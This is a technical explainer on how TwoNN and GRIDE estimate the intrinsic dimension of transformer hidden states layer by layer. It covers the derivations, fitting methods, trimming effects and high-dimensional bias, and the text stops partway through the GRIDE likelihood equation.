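# TwoNN intrinsic dimension across transformer layers: finding where activations expand and compress

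## What intrinsic dimension means for a layer's activations

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a set of points is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point within it. A thread hanging in a room has ID 1 because one number, the distance from its end, locates any point on it, even though each point has three coordinates in the room. TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", estimates ID from a sample of points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on images and molecular simulations. Researchers have since applied it, along with related estimators, to neural networks. To study a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, they collect the activations at every layer, estimate each layer's ID separately, and plot the estimates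 against depth. This curve, called the ID profile, usually rises in the early or middle layers and falls later.

### From texts to clouds of points

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block combines information from the current position and earlier ones. The MLP block, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector; each computes an update and adds it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps for position $i$ in layer $l$ as

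$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}),$$

where $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ holds the previous layer's vectors at all positions up to $i$, and FFN is the MLP block. (Some models, Pythia among them, compute both updates from the same starting vector and add them together.)

The vector that accumulates these updates is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Its value for one token after a given layer is a hidden state. Because the blocks only add to the vector, its number of coordinates, the ambient dimension $D$, is the same at every layer.

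Elhage and colleagues also point out that the individual coordinates are not special. Rotating the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, does not change the model's behavior. A measurement that depended on particular coordinates would therefore be partly arbitrary. TwoNN avoids this problem because it uses only the distances between hidden states, which rotation does not change.

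A text of twenty tokens produces twenty hidden states at each layer, so a researcher who wants one point per text has to choose which to use. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses the last-token representation, which is the hidden state at the final position. In a left-to-right model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final position has access to the whole text. The model also predicts the next token from this position.

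Their experiment used five models of roughly seven billion parameters, each with 32 layers and $D = 4096$. They ran $N = 10{,}000$ short sequences through each model, drawn at random from a corpus such as WikiText. Each layer then gives a table with 10,000 rows and 4096 columns or, geometrically, a cloud of 10,000 points with 4096 coordinates each. Every layer processes the same texts, so row 57 at layer 3 and row 57 at layer 30 belong to the same sequence. Only the positions of the points change from layer to layer, and with them the distances between texts.

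### Counting coordinates, and counting them properly

Each point on the helix $(\cos t, \sin t, t)$ has three coordinates, but only $t$ is free to vary, so the helix's ID is 1. A sheet of paper rolled up like a Swiss roll also sits in three-dimensional space, but its ID is 2 because any point on it can be located by its distance along the paper and its height. Rolling the paper bends it without adding a new direction to move in along its surface. Facco and colleagues drew 2,500 points from such a roll, and TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.01. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives a more familiar example, the world's cities in three Cartesian coordinates. The cities lie on a sphere, so latitude and longitude are enough to locate them.

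The informal definition does not give a finite sample a unique dimension. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a single curve can always be drawn through every point of a dataset, so one coordinate, the position along the curve, is enough to locate them all. One could equally well treat the points as isolated dots of dimension 0. The curve is a bad description because points that are close together in the cloud may be far apart along it, but the dataset does not specify which neighbourhoods are the real ones. Binnie and colleagues conclude that a finite dataset has no ID. Only the support of the distribution that generated the data, the region of space where its probability lies, has one.

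A transformer layer's ID is a property of all the hidden states that the model would produce on the population of texts from which the researcher sampled. The researcher estimates it from the 10,000 sampled points.

A definition in terms of probability makes this exact. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use the pointwise dimension, which they credit to work by Young in 1982. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the points and $B(x,r)$ the ball of radius $r$ around a point $x$. When the limit exists, the pointwise dimension at $x$ is

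$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \downarrow 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

The probability inside a small ball grows with the radius at a rate that depends on the dimension. On a thread, doubling the radius doubles the length of thread inside the ball, and so doubles the probability. On a sheet, it multiplies the probability by four, and in a solid block by eight. In $d$ dimensions, with a roughly even density, the probability is about $c\,r^d$ for some constant $c$. Its logarithm is $\log c + d \log r$, and dividing by $\log r$ gives $d + \log c / \log r$. As $r$ shrinks to zero, $\log r$ goes to minus infinity, so the second term goes to zero, leaving $d$.

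The constant's effect fades slowly, though. For points spread evenly over a flat sheet of area 1, the probability in a small ball of radius $r$ is $\pi r^2$. The fraction in the definition is then 1.50 at $r = 0.1$, 1.83 at $r = 0.001$, and only 1.92 when $r$ is a millionth. Comparing two radii works much better. The ball of radius $2r$ holds four times the probability of the ball of radius $r$, and $\log 4 / \log 2$ is 2 without $r$ having to shrink, because the unknown constant cancels. TwoNN relies on the same cancellation when it divides the distance from a point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest.

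The pointwise dimension can differ from point to point. On a flag, for example, it is 2 on the cloth and 1 along the cord, if the cord is thin enough to count as a line. A single number describes a whole layer completely only if nearly all the points share one value. The points on a smooth surface do, and the choice of definition hardly matters there either, because the topological, Hausdorff, box-counting and correlation dimensions that Binnie and colleagues review all agree.

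The limit counts every direction in which a layer's activations vary, however slightly, but we would like to know how many directions they vary along appreciably. Facco and colleagues give the example of a simulated molecule. With $N$ atoms and no constraint on the bond lengths, its configurations have ID $3N$, since every atom can move a little in every direction. Most of those motions are tiny, and the useful number is the much smaller count of "soft" directions in which the molecule moves appreciably. A finite sample can't reach the limit anyway, because a ball around a point contains no evidence until it reaches the nearest neighbour.

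### Three other numbers

ID is easy to confuse with the ambient dimension $D$, which the model's architecture fixes and which is the same for every input text. The ID cannot exceed $D$ and appears to be far below it. Cheng and colleagues report ID estimates of the order of ten in their models, where $D$ is 4096.

The linear effective dimension is easier to confuse with the ID, because it is also measured from the point cloud. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The linear effective dimension is the number of these directions needed to keep a chosen share of the total variance, often 99%. For points spread evenly around a circle, the variance splits equally between two directions, so the linear effective dimension is 2, while the ID is 1.

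The number of components PCA keeps can exceed the ID by any amount. The closed curve $(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \ldots, \cos 500t, \sin 500t)$ has an ID of 1, but its 1,000 coordinates are all uncorrelated and have the same variance, so PCA keeps 990 components at the 99% cut-off. PCA therefore recovers the ID only when the data lie on a flat subspace. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) contrasts a single global linear rank with the degrees of freedom that describe the data locally. Locality matters at least as much as nonlinearity, since running PCA on a small neighbourhood, where the surface is nearly flat, gives a count close to the ID. Binnie and colleagues warn, however, that this count can be very sensitive to the cut-off.

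Language models show a similar gap. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) measured both quantities in the Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. TwoNN gave an ID of the order of ten, while PCA at 99% gave a linear dimension of the order of a thousand. The linear dimension grew in proportion to $D$ across models (the correlation was above 0.99), but the ID showed no significant dependence on $D$. Larger models therefore spread the same kind of text over more linear directions without giving it more local freedom, as measured by TwoNN. The linear dimension is a property of the model in its own right, not a poor estimate of the ID, because transformer blocks take their input from the residual stream through linear maps.

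In work on training and fine-tuning, "intrinsic dimension" has a largely unrelated meaning: it counts directions in the space of a model's parameters. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduces it with a toy problem of 1,000 parameters in which the first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. With these ten constraints, the solutions fill a flat space of 990 dimensions, and the problem's intrinsic dimension is the remaining 10.

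For a real network, they freeze the initial weights $\theta_0$ and a random matrix $P$, set $\theta = \theta_0 + P\theta^{(d)}$, and train only the $d$ numbers in $\theta^{(d)}$. They raise $d$ until the network reaches 90% of the performance of one trained in full. A handwritten-digit classifier with 199,210 weights reached this threshold at a $d$ of about 750. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the procedure to pretrained language models and found that RoBERTa-Large reached the threshold on a paraphrase-detection task at $d = 207$.

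Those 207 directions have no bearing on whether a layer's hidden states have ID 10 or 50. The parameter count describes a model together with a task and comes from many training runs, whereas a layer's ID describes a set of activations in a model with fixed weights. According to *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026), the parameter count estimated from gradient-based training also varies with the chosen tolerance and optimiser. From here on, ID means the dimension of a set of activations.

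### The manifold hypothesis

Discussions of a layer's ID usually assume the manifold hypothesis, which holds that the kinds of high-dimensional data people care about tend to lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space of some fixed dimension when one zooms in far enough on any of its points, as the surface of the Earth looks like a plane. The hypothesis appears to hold in some cases. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, cite a study which found that 3 × 3 image patches, treated as points in nine dimensions, lie close to a two-dimensional surface. The general claim remains debated, as Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge, and text poses a further difficulty because its vocabulary is finite.

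Fefferman and colleagues treat the hypothesis as something to test, asking whether any manifold of dimension $d$, with limited volume $V$ and limited bending, passes close to the data. They measure bending by the reach, $\tau$, the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has just one nearest point on it. For a circle, the reach is the radius. Their procedure covers a candidate surface with small cylinders, fits a piece of surface inside each, and patches the pieces together. The number of samples it requires includes a term $V/\tau^d$. With $d = 10$ and a reach of 0.1 (in units where all the data fit in a ball of radius 1), $1/\tau^d$ alone is ten billion, so 10,000 texts would be far too few to fit the surface this way.

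Nearest-neighbour estimators need no equation for the surface, no coordinates on it and no variance cut-off. Suppose there are $N$ points and a ball around one of them contains probability $p$. On average, the ball holds about $Np$ of the other points, so the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour is roughly the radius at which the probability reaches $k/N$. A list of neighbour distances is therefore a noisy record of how probability grows with radius. The pointwise dimension measures this growth rate. The main requirement is that the density be about constant across each small neighbourhood, which for TwoNN extends only as far as the second neighbour. Curvature on larger scales does not affect the estimate, which is why the Swiss roll has an estimated dimension of 2.

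The estimate gives the number of directions but doesn't identify them or show what varies along them. It also doesn't test the manifold hypothesis, because the calculation returns a number for practically any set of distinct points, whether or not they lie near a manifold. An estimate of 12 means that the neighbour distances are distributed as they would be on an evenly sampled 12-dimensional surface. Concluding that the hidden states lie on such a surface also requires assuming the manifold hypothesis.

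Schulte and Rügamer note that the number of coordinates, $D$, is 4096 at every layer of the Llama, Mistral and Pythia models they examined, so it cannot account for any change in the estimate with depth. In many image networks, $D$ varies from layer to layer, which might itself change the estimate. The texts are also the same at every layer of the language models. TwoNN is used to track how the estimated number of independent directions changes as each layer adds its update to the activations for those texts.

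## How TwoNN estimates dimension from two neighbour distances

TwoNN estimates dimension from the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. (From here on, $\mu$ means this ratio, not the probability distribution in the definition of pointwise dimension.) The ratio is always at least 1, and it tends to be larger in low-dimensional clouds. In a one-dimensional cloud, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In a ten-dimensional cloud, it is at least 25% farther away for only about one point in ten. Facco and colleagues derived the exact distribution of the ratio in each dimension, and TwoNN finds the dimension whose distribution best matches the observed ratios.

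### Why the density cancels

Suppose that near some point the data fill $d$ dimensions evenly, with an average of $\rho$ points per unit of $d$-dimensional volume, and that each point falls independently of the others. The points then form a homogeneous Poisson process, so a region of volume $V$ contains $\rho V$ points on average and is empty with probability $e^{-\rho V}$. A sample of $N$ texts has a fixed size, so it is only approximately a Poisson process, but Schulte and Rügamer cite a standard result that the approximation holds in small neighbourhoods when $N$ is large.

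A ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions has volume $\omega_d r^d$, where $\omega_d$ is a constant ($\pi$ when $d = 2$). Facco and colleagues compare the volume of the ball that reaches out to the first neighbour with the volume of the shell between the first neighbour and the second:

$$v_1 = \omega_d r_1^d, \qquad v_2 = \omega_d (r_2^d - r_1^d).$$

The first volume, $v_1$, exceeds $v$ exactly when the ball of volume $v$ around the point contains no other points, which has probability $e^{-\rho v}$. So $v_1$ follows an exponential distribution with rate $\rho$. The same argument applies beyond the first neighbour, so $v_2$ has the same distribution and is independent of $v_1$.

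In a crowded part of the cloud both volumes are small, and in a sparse part both are large, but the distribution of their quotient is the same everywhere. For two independent exponential variables with equal rates, the quotient exceeds $t$ with probability $1/(1+t)$, whatever the rate. The constant $\omega_d$ cancels too, leaving $v_2/v_1 = \mu^d - 1$. The neighbour ratio therefore exceeds a value $m$ when $v_2/v_1$ exceeds $m^d - 1$, which happens with probability $1/m^d$. Its cumulative distribution, the probability of a ratio no larger than $\mu$, is

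$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad \mu \ge 1.$$

This is a Pareto distribution, and $d$ is its only unknown.

A quicker way to derive the same result uses the ball that is centred on a point and just reaches its second neighbour. The first neighbour is the only other point inside this ball, and if the density is constant, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's exceeds 2 only if the first neighbour falls in the inner ball of half the radius, which has a quarter of the volume in two dimensions and less than a thousandth of it in ten.

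### Two ways to fit the dimension

The first method is maximum likelihood, which picks the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most probable. Differentiating $F$ gives the density $d\mu^{-d-1}$, so the log-likelihood of $N$ ratios, treated as independent, is $N \log d - (d+1)\sum \log \mu_i$, with natural logarithms throughout. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^N \log \mu_i}.$$

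The average of $\log \mu$ estimates $1/d$, so its reciprocal, $N/\sum \log \mu$, estimates $d$. This estimate is slightly too large on average, by a factor of $N/(N-1)$. *intRinsic* (Denti, 2022), which documents a software package for dimension estimation, removes the bias by replacing $N$ with $N-1$ in the numerator. With 10,000 texts the correction is negligible.

Facco and colleagues used a line fit instead. Rearranging $F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}$ gives

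$$-\log(1 - F(\mu)) = d \log \mu,$$

so a plot of $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$ should be a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. The true $F$ is unknown, but sorting the ratios gives an approximation, in which the $i$-th smallest of $N$ ratios has $F = i/N$. Least squares then gives the slope.

Five ratios are enough to show both calculations.

| $\mu$ | $\log \mu$ | $F = i/N$ | $-\log(1-F)$ |
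|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.0198 | 0.2 | 0.223 |
| 1.05 | 0.0488 | 0.4 | 0.511 |
| 1.08 | 0.0770 | 0.6 | 0.916 |
| 1.12 | 0.1133 | 0.8 | 1.609 |
| 1.25 | 0.2231 | 1.0 | infinite |

The logarithms sum to 0.482. Maximum likelihood gives $5/0.482$, or about 10.4, and the corrected version gives $4/0.482$, or about 8.3. The line fit omits the largest ratio, because $-\log(1-F)$ is infinite there, and the slope through the other four points is 13.1. With only five ratios, a spread from 8 to 13 is not surprising. Schulte and Rügamer note that the two methods agree as $N$ grows if the ratios follow the Pareto law.

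### Dropping the largest ratios

Facco and colleagues recommend leaving out the largest 10% of ratios, not just the last point. Least squares through the origin gives most weight to the points farthest to the right, so a few extreme ratios can tilt the line. They compared the fits with and without these ratios on three sets of 2,500 points. Dropping them changed the estimate for a 14-dimensional cube from 14.09 to 13.91 and left the estimate for the Swiss roll at 2.01. The third set was a 20-dimensional cloud with Cauchy-distributed distances from the centre, which put some points very far out. There the estimate went from 6.05 to 22.16, which is slightly too high but much closer to 20.

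Denti got quite different results on another Swiss roll, this one of 1,000 points. His line fit gave 1.97 with every ratio included, 2.25 without the top 1%, 2.60 without the top 5%, and 3.00 without the top 10%. He attributes the deterioration to lost information about the tail of the distribution, but most of it probably comes from ranking the ratios after trimming them. Facco and colleagues rank the ratios before dropping the largest 10%, so the remaining points stay on the original line and $F$ stops at 0.9. Ranking only the ratios that remain stretches $F$ back up to 1 and makes the line too steep. For ratios that follow the Pareto law exactly, this raises the slope by about 8%, 26% and 45% at the three levels of trimming, which would turn a dimension of 2 into 2.16, 2.52 and 2.90.

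The maximum-likelihood formula has the same weakness. Without the ratio of 1.25, the five-point example gives $4/0.259$, or 15.5, instead of 10.4. In a large sample, dropping the top 10% and applying the formula to the rest inflates the estimate by about a third. Two published profiles both described as "TwoNN with 10% discarded" may therefore differ by a constant factor unrelated to geometry. This changes the height of the peak but not its position.

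### Small differences in distance

Setting $F$ to one half gives the median ratio, $2^{1/d}$. It is 1.414 in two dimensions, 1.072 in ten and 1.035 in twenty. Distinguishing ten dimensions from twenty therefore requires detecting whether the second neighbour is typically 7% or 3.5% farther away than the first.

Random error is not the main difficulty, because it shrinks as the number of points grows. If the Pareto law holds, $\log\mu$ has mean and standard deviation $1/d$, so the standard error of $\hat d$ from $N$ points is about $d/\sqrt N$. The 95% interval for the five-point example runs from 3.4 to 21, but with 10,000 points and a dimension of 10, the standard error is only 0.1.

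This figure is somewhat optimistic because TwoNN treats the ratios as independent. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Network Ensembles* points out that they are not. For example, two points that are each other's nearest neighbours share the same $r_1$. Binnie and colleagues report an argument that, when an estimator uses $k$ neighbours, the sample still behaves like roughly $N/k$ independent groups. Counting only $N/2$ independent ratios for TwoNN would raise the standard error in the example from 0.1 to 0.14, which is still small.

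Systematic distortions matter more, especially in high dimensions. Suppose some defect in the data adds 0.01 to the average of $\log\mu$. A true dimension of 10 then gives an estimate of $1/(0.1 + 0.01)$, or 9.1, but a true dimension of 50 gives $1/(0.02 + 0.01)$, or 33. A larger sample narrows the error bar around the wrong value. Denti drew 500 points from a five-dimensional cube and estimated a dimension of 4.46, with a 95% interval from 4.08 to 4.87, which excludes the true value of 5.

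Multiplying every distance by the same factor does not change the TwoNN estimate, because $r_1$ and $r_2$ both scale by that factor and their ratio stays the same. For example, if one layer's hidden states were the previous layer's multiplied by three, TwoNN would return the same estimate for both layers.

Rescaling a single coordinate can change the TwoNN estimate from any finite sample, although it doesn't change the intrinsic dimension unless it flattens that coordinate completely. If a point at the origin has neighbours at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1.1)$, its ratio is 1.1. Doubling the second coordinate makes the ratio 2.2. Halving it instead brings the second neighbour in to 0.55, which makes it the nearest, and the ratio becomes 1.82. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a square of side 1 and its width is then shrunk by a factor of a million, the resulting strip is still two-dimensional.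 But neighbouring points are about 0.0001 apart along its length, a hundred times its width, so TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1.

### Using more neighbours

TwoNN grew out of an estimator that Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004. Their method looks at $k$ neighbours of each point $x$ instead of two. Given the distance $r_k$ to the farthest of them, the other $k-1$ are scattered evenly inside the ball, and each value of $\log(r_k/r_i)$ is exponential with mean $1/d$, just like $\log \mu$. Averaging them and taking the reciprocal gives an estimate for that point:

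$$\hat d_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \log\frac{r_k(x)}{r_i(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

With $k = 2$ there is only one term, and the estimate is $1/\log\mu$. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean of the estimates for different points, which fails badly when $k$ is this small. The five ratios used above give estimates of 50.5, 20.5, 13.0, 8.8 and 4.5. Their mean is 19.5, because the point with the smallest ratio dominates. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2005 that a single likelihood for all the points leads instead to the harmonic mean, which is found by averaging the reciprocals and inverting the result. For the five ratios this gives 10.4, the same as the maximum-likelihood version of TwoNN.

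A larger $k$ reduces the variance of the estimate at each point. Binnie and colleagues give this variance as about $d^2/(k-3)$, after a small correction that replaces $k-1$ with $k-2$. At $k = 20$ the standard deviation is about a quarter of $d$, so the estimate at a single point starts to be informative, whereas for TwoNN only the pooled estimate is. But the density must be constant, and the surface nearly flat, out to the twentieth neighbour.

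In experiments with 2,500 points on a six-dimensional sphere, Binnie and colleagues found that the Levina–Bickel estimator worked best with the harmonic mean and a small $k$. TwoNN's estimates varied comparatively widely from sample to sample, but it needed little tuning and gave good results on low-dimensional data with as few as 625 or 1,250 points. For a cloud of 10,000 hidden states, where random error is already small, using only neighbours close to each point usually matters more than reducing the variation in individual estimates.

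### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires independent points, data that vary continuously, and a constant density around each point out to its second neighbour. The line fit also assumes that one value of $d$ describes the whole point cloud.

Independence depends on how the researcher collects the texts. Ten thousand overlapping windows from one novel are not independent draws, and no calculation on the distances can correct this. If each window's closest neighbours are the windows next to it in the book, the ratios describe the text's path through the activation space and may provide little information about the wider population of texts.

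Density is never exactly constant, but the resulting error should shrink as the sample grows and the neighbourhoods get smaller. Facco and colleagues tested this on a Gaussian cloud and a Cauchy cloud, whose densities vary, and on a sphere, which is curved but evenly filled. They used 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, with 20 to 25,000 points, and averaged each estimate over 200 samples. The estimates all approached the true dimension as the number of points increased, faster in low dimensions than in high ones. For a 20-dimensional Cauchy cloud, TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 22, while DANCo, an estimator that also uses the angles between neighbours, estimated about 13. Using only two neighbours evidently helps when the density is very uneven.

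TwoNN assumes that points come from a continuous distribution, which rules out identical points. Two identical points have $r_1 = 0$ and no usable ratio, so Denti's software removes duplicates first. Doimo (2025) explains in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* that, at slightly larger distances, small random noise can spread points in extra directions and raise the estimate. GRIDE was designed to handle this noise.

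The choice of distance can also break the assumptions. *The intrinsic dimension of protein sequence evolution* describes an attempt to apply TwoNN to a family of proteins with a distance that cannot exceed 1. The points in the plot of $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$ formed a curve that no straight line could fit. The cap on the distance caused this, and the remedy was to use only neighbourhoods with a radius well below 1.

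A curved plot can also mean that different parts of the cloud have different dimensions. Denti mixed 500 points each from Gaussian clouds of dimension 1, 3 and 5. The median ratio was 1.30, but the largest was 5,874, because ratios in one dimension are often enormous. The plot curved, and the line fit and maximum likelihood gave different estimates of the dimension. Either a curved plot or a disagreement between the two methods is a reason to distrust a single estimate.

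When TwoNN is applied to a mixture, the estimate is pulled towards the lower dimensions because the formula averages $1/d$. If half a cloud has dimension 5 and the other half has dimension 20, and the halves are well separated, the average $\log\mu$ is $(0.2 + 0.05)/2 = 0.125$. This gives an estimate of 8, which is below the mean dimension of 12.5. A layer's estimate could therefore fall because a small share of the texts has collapsed onto a few directions, even if the rest have not changed. Checking the plot for each layer takes little effort and can reveal a mixture, but a straight line is weaker evidence than a bent one because Pareto distributions with different $d$ overlap so much that a mild mixture can look like a single dimension.

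### Why high dimensions come out too low

As the dimension grows, even a point's nearest neighbours become far away. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a cube of side 1, a ball that contains two neighbours on average has a radius of 0.008 in two dimensions, 0.39 in ten, and 0.78 in twenty, ignoring the cube's boundary. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.39 fits inside the cube only if every coordinate of its centre lies between 0.39 and 0.61. Fewer than one point in a million satisfies this, so almost every neighbourhood extends outside the cube.

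The part of the ball outside the boundary contains no data. As the ball grows, a larger share of it lies outside, so the probability inside grows more slowly than $r^d$. The second neighbour is then farther away, relative to the first, than the Pareto law predicts, and the estimate is too low. Facco and colleagues avoided this in their 14-dimensional example by joining opposite faces of the cube, so that a point near one face has neighbours across the join. For ordinary cubes and Gaussian clouds, they report overestimates instead, which they attribute to sharp boundaries. That is hard to reconcile with Denti's estimate of 4.46 for a five-dimensional cube, or with the geometric argument above.

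Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator with $k = 20$ on balls of known dimension, over a wide range of dimensions. For each dimension, they drew 5,000 points uniformly from the ball and repeated this 20 times. Both estimators gave values that were too low, and the error grew sharply with the true dimension. Changing $k$ did not fix this. They also fixed the true dimension at 50 and varied $D$, the number of coordinates in the surrounding space. This made little difference, so the error comes from the intrinsic dimension rather than $D$.

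A 50-dimensional ball gives a rough idea of the error's size. Only $0.9^{50}$ of its volume, about half a percent, lies within nine-tenths of the radius from the centre, so nearly all the points are close to the surface. For a point on the surface, with 5,000 others in the ball, the nearest neighbour is typically one radius away. At that distance, the probability that another point lies within distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^{34}$, not $r^{50}$, so an estimator based on neighbour distances should return about 34.

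More data improves the estimate only slowly. In ten dimensions, doubling the number of points shrinks the distance to the second neighbour by a factor of $2^{1/10}$, or about 7%, and halving that distance takes 1,024 times as many points. Binnie and colleagues tested a range of estimators on samples of 625 to 5,000 points and found that accuracy improved slowly with sample size and that most methods performed poorly above about six dimensions.

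Because of this bias, researchers usually describe their estimates for neural networks as lower bounds, which is reasonable but not guaranteed to be correct. Binnie and colleagues found that overestimates were common on $SO(n)$, the set of rotations of $n$-dimensional space, which is a curved surface with no edge. With 2,500 points from $SO(4)$, which has dimension 6, the Levina–Bickel estimate settled above 6 as $k$ increased, while on a sphere of the same dimension it settled below 6. They therefore warn against correcting estimates with a factor calibrated on balls or spheres, since nobody knows beforehand which shape a real dataset resembles.

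TwoNN's bias can put the layers of an ID profile in the wrong order, because it depends on edges, density and curvature as well as the true dimension, and a transformer block can change all three without changing the dimension. A bias that depended only on the true dimension would flatten the peak, turning 50 into about 34 while barely changing a value of 5, but it would keep the layers in the right order. Schulte and Rügamer argue, from a theorem about how dimension can change between layers, that the order is in fact wrong.

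## How GRIDE checks the estimate at larger scales

TwoNN measures dimension at the distance between a point and its two nearest neighbours. That distance depends on how many points the researcher collected, and the estimate can change with it. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) develops GRIDE from TwoNN. GRIDE repeats the measurement with neighbours farther away to show how the estimate changes with distance.

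### Why the estimate depends on distance

Suppose each point on a flat sheet of side 1 is moved up or down at random, typically by 0.01. If the sample is so dense that nearest neighbours are only 0.001 apart, that distance is much smaller than the thickness of the noise layer. A point's neighbours are then spread around it in all three directions, and TwoNN gives an estimate near 3. If nearest neighbours are 0.1 apart, a typical height difference of 0.014 lengthens the distance between them by only 1%, and the estimate is close to 2.

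The ID of this noisy sheet is strictly 3, but a researcher usually wants 2. Collecting more data makes TwoNN worse at finding the 2, because neighbours get closer together and noise makes up more of the distance between them. Noise in many directions also affects larger distances than noise in one. With 20 noisy directions instead of one, the typical displacement between two points grows from 0.014 to 0.063, which lengthens a distance of 0.1 by 18%.

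Large distances cause different problems. On a rolled-up sheet, a ball wider than the gap between turns takes in points from the next turn, which can raise the estimate. A ball that extends past the sheet's edge takes in empty space, which lowers the estimate. Uneven density also matters more, because the density has to stay constant over a larger region. Denti and colleagues measured the effect of edges with 10,000 points in cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions. The estimates fell further below the true dimension as the neighbourhoods grew, and approached 1 when the neighbourhoods covered nearly the whole sample.

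If the noise is much smaller than the distances over which the surface bends or the density changes, the estimate may stay roughly constant over a range of scales in between. This range is the plateau, and researchers take the estimate there as the number of directions that matter.

### Decimation

The older way to look for a plateau is decimation, or running TwoNN on random subsets of the data. Removing points at random leaves the rest farther apart, so smaller subsets correspond to larger scales. Facco and colleagues tried this on 50,000 points from a plane with a little noise in 20 other directions. They divided the points into blocks of equal size, ran TwoNN on each block and averaged the results. With blocks of about 1,000 points, the estimate levelled off at 2. It was higher for larger blocks, where the noise began to affect the estimate, and fell towards 1 for very small ones, because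 any two points lie on a line. They also found a plateau at 13.4 for images of handwritten 2s, using subsets of 300 to 500 images, while the full set of 1,032 gave a higher value.

Decimation makes TwoNN less precise. Keeping one text in 32 from a sample of 10,000 leaves 312 texts, and for a dimension of 10 the standard error rises from 0.1 to nearly 0.6. Averaging over all 32 blocks recovers most of the lost precision, but it can't remove the bias from fitting very few points. In one of the tests by Denti and colleagues, the blocks at the largest scale held 12 points each.

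Decimation also changes the scale very little in high dimensions, because the distance between neighbours depends only weakly on the number of points. Keeping a quarter of the points doubles this distance in two dimensions but increases it by only 15% in ten. For the handwritten 2s, reducing the set from 1,032 images to 400 increases it by about 7%.

### The GRIDE formula

GRIDE keeps every point and uses more distant neighbours. The neighbour ratio becomes

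$$\mu = \frac{r_{2k}}{r_k},$$

where $r_k$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The number $k$ is the scale. At $k = 1$ the ratio is the one TwoNN uses, and at $k = 32$ it compares the 64th neighbour with the 32nd. This reaches about as far as TwoNN does on a random subset of one point in 32.

Some papers use $k$ for the farther neighbour instead, as in the Levina–Bickel estimator. In that notation, TwoNN is $k = 2$, and $k = 64$ corresponds to $k = 32$ here.

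The distribution of the ratio follows from the same argument as for TwoNN. If the density is constant out to the $2k$-th neighbour, the other $2k-1$ neighbours are scattered evenly inside the ball that just reaches it. The $k$-th is the middle one in order of distance, so the ball that reaches it has about half the volume of the larger ball. The exact fraction is $(r_k/r_{2k})^d$, or $\mu^{-d}$, so $\mu^d$ is about 2 at every scale.

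More precisely, the fraction follows a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $k$, which is symmetric about one half. Rewriting it in terms of $\mu$ gives the density that Denti and colleagues derived:

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}}, \qquad \mu > 1,$$

where $B(k,k) = ((k-1)!)^2/(2k-1)!$. At $k = 1$, both $B(k,k)$ and the factor $(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}$ equal 1. What remains is $d\mu^{-d-1}$, the Pareto density behind TwoNN.

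The median ratio stays at $2^{1/d}$, as in TwoNN, but the ratios cluster more tightly around it as $k$ grows. If the true dimension is 10, the estimate from a single point's ratio falls between about 3 and 400 in 95% of cases at $k = 1$, and between about 7 and 15 at $k = 32$.

To combine $N$ points, GRIDE chooses the $d$ that makes their ratios most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

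$$\frac{N}{d} + (k-1)\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{\mu_i^d \log \mu_i}{\mu_i^d - 1} - (2k-1)\sum_{i=1}^N \log \mu_i = 0.$$

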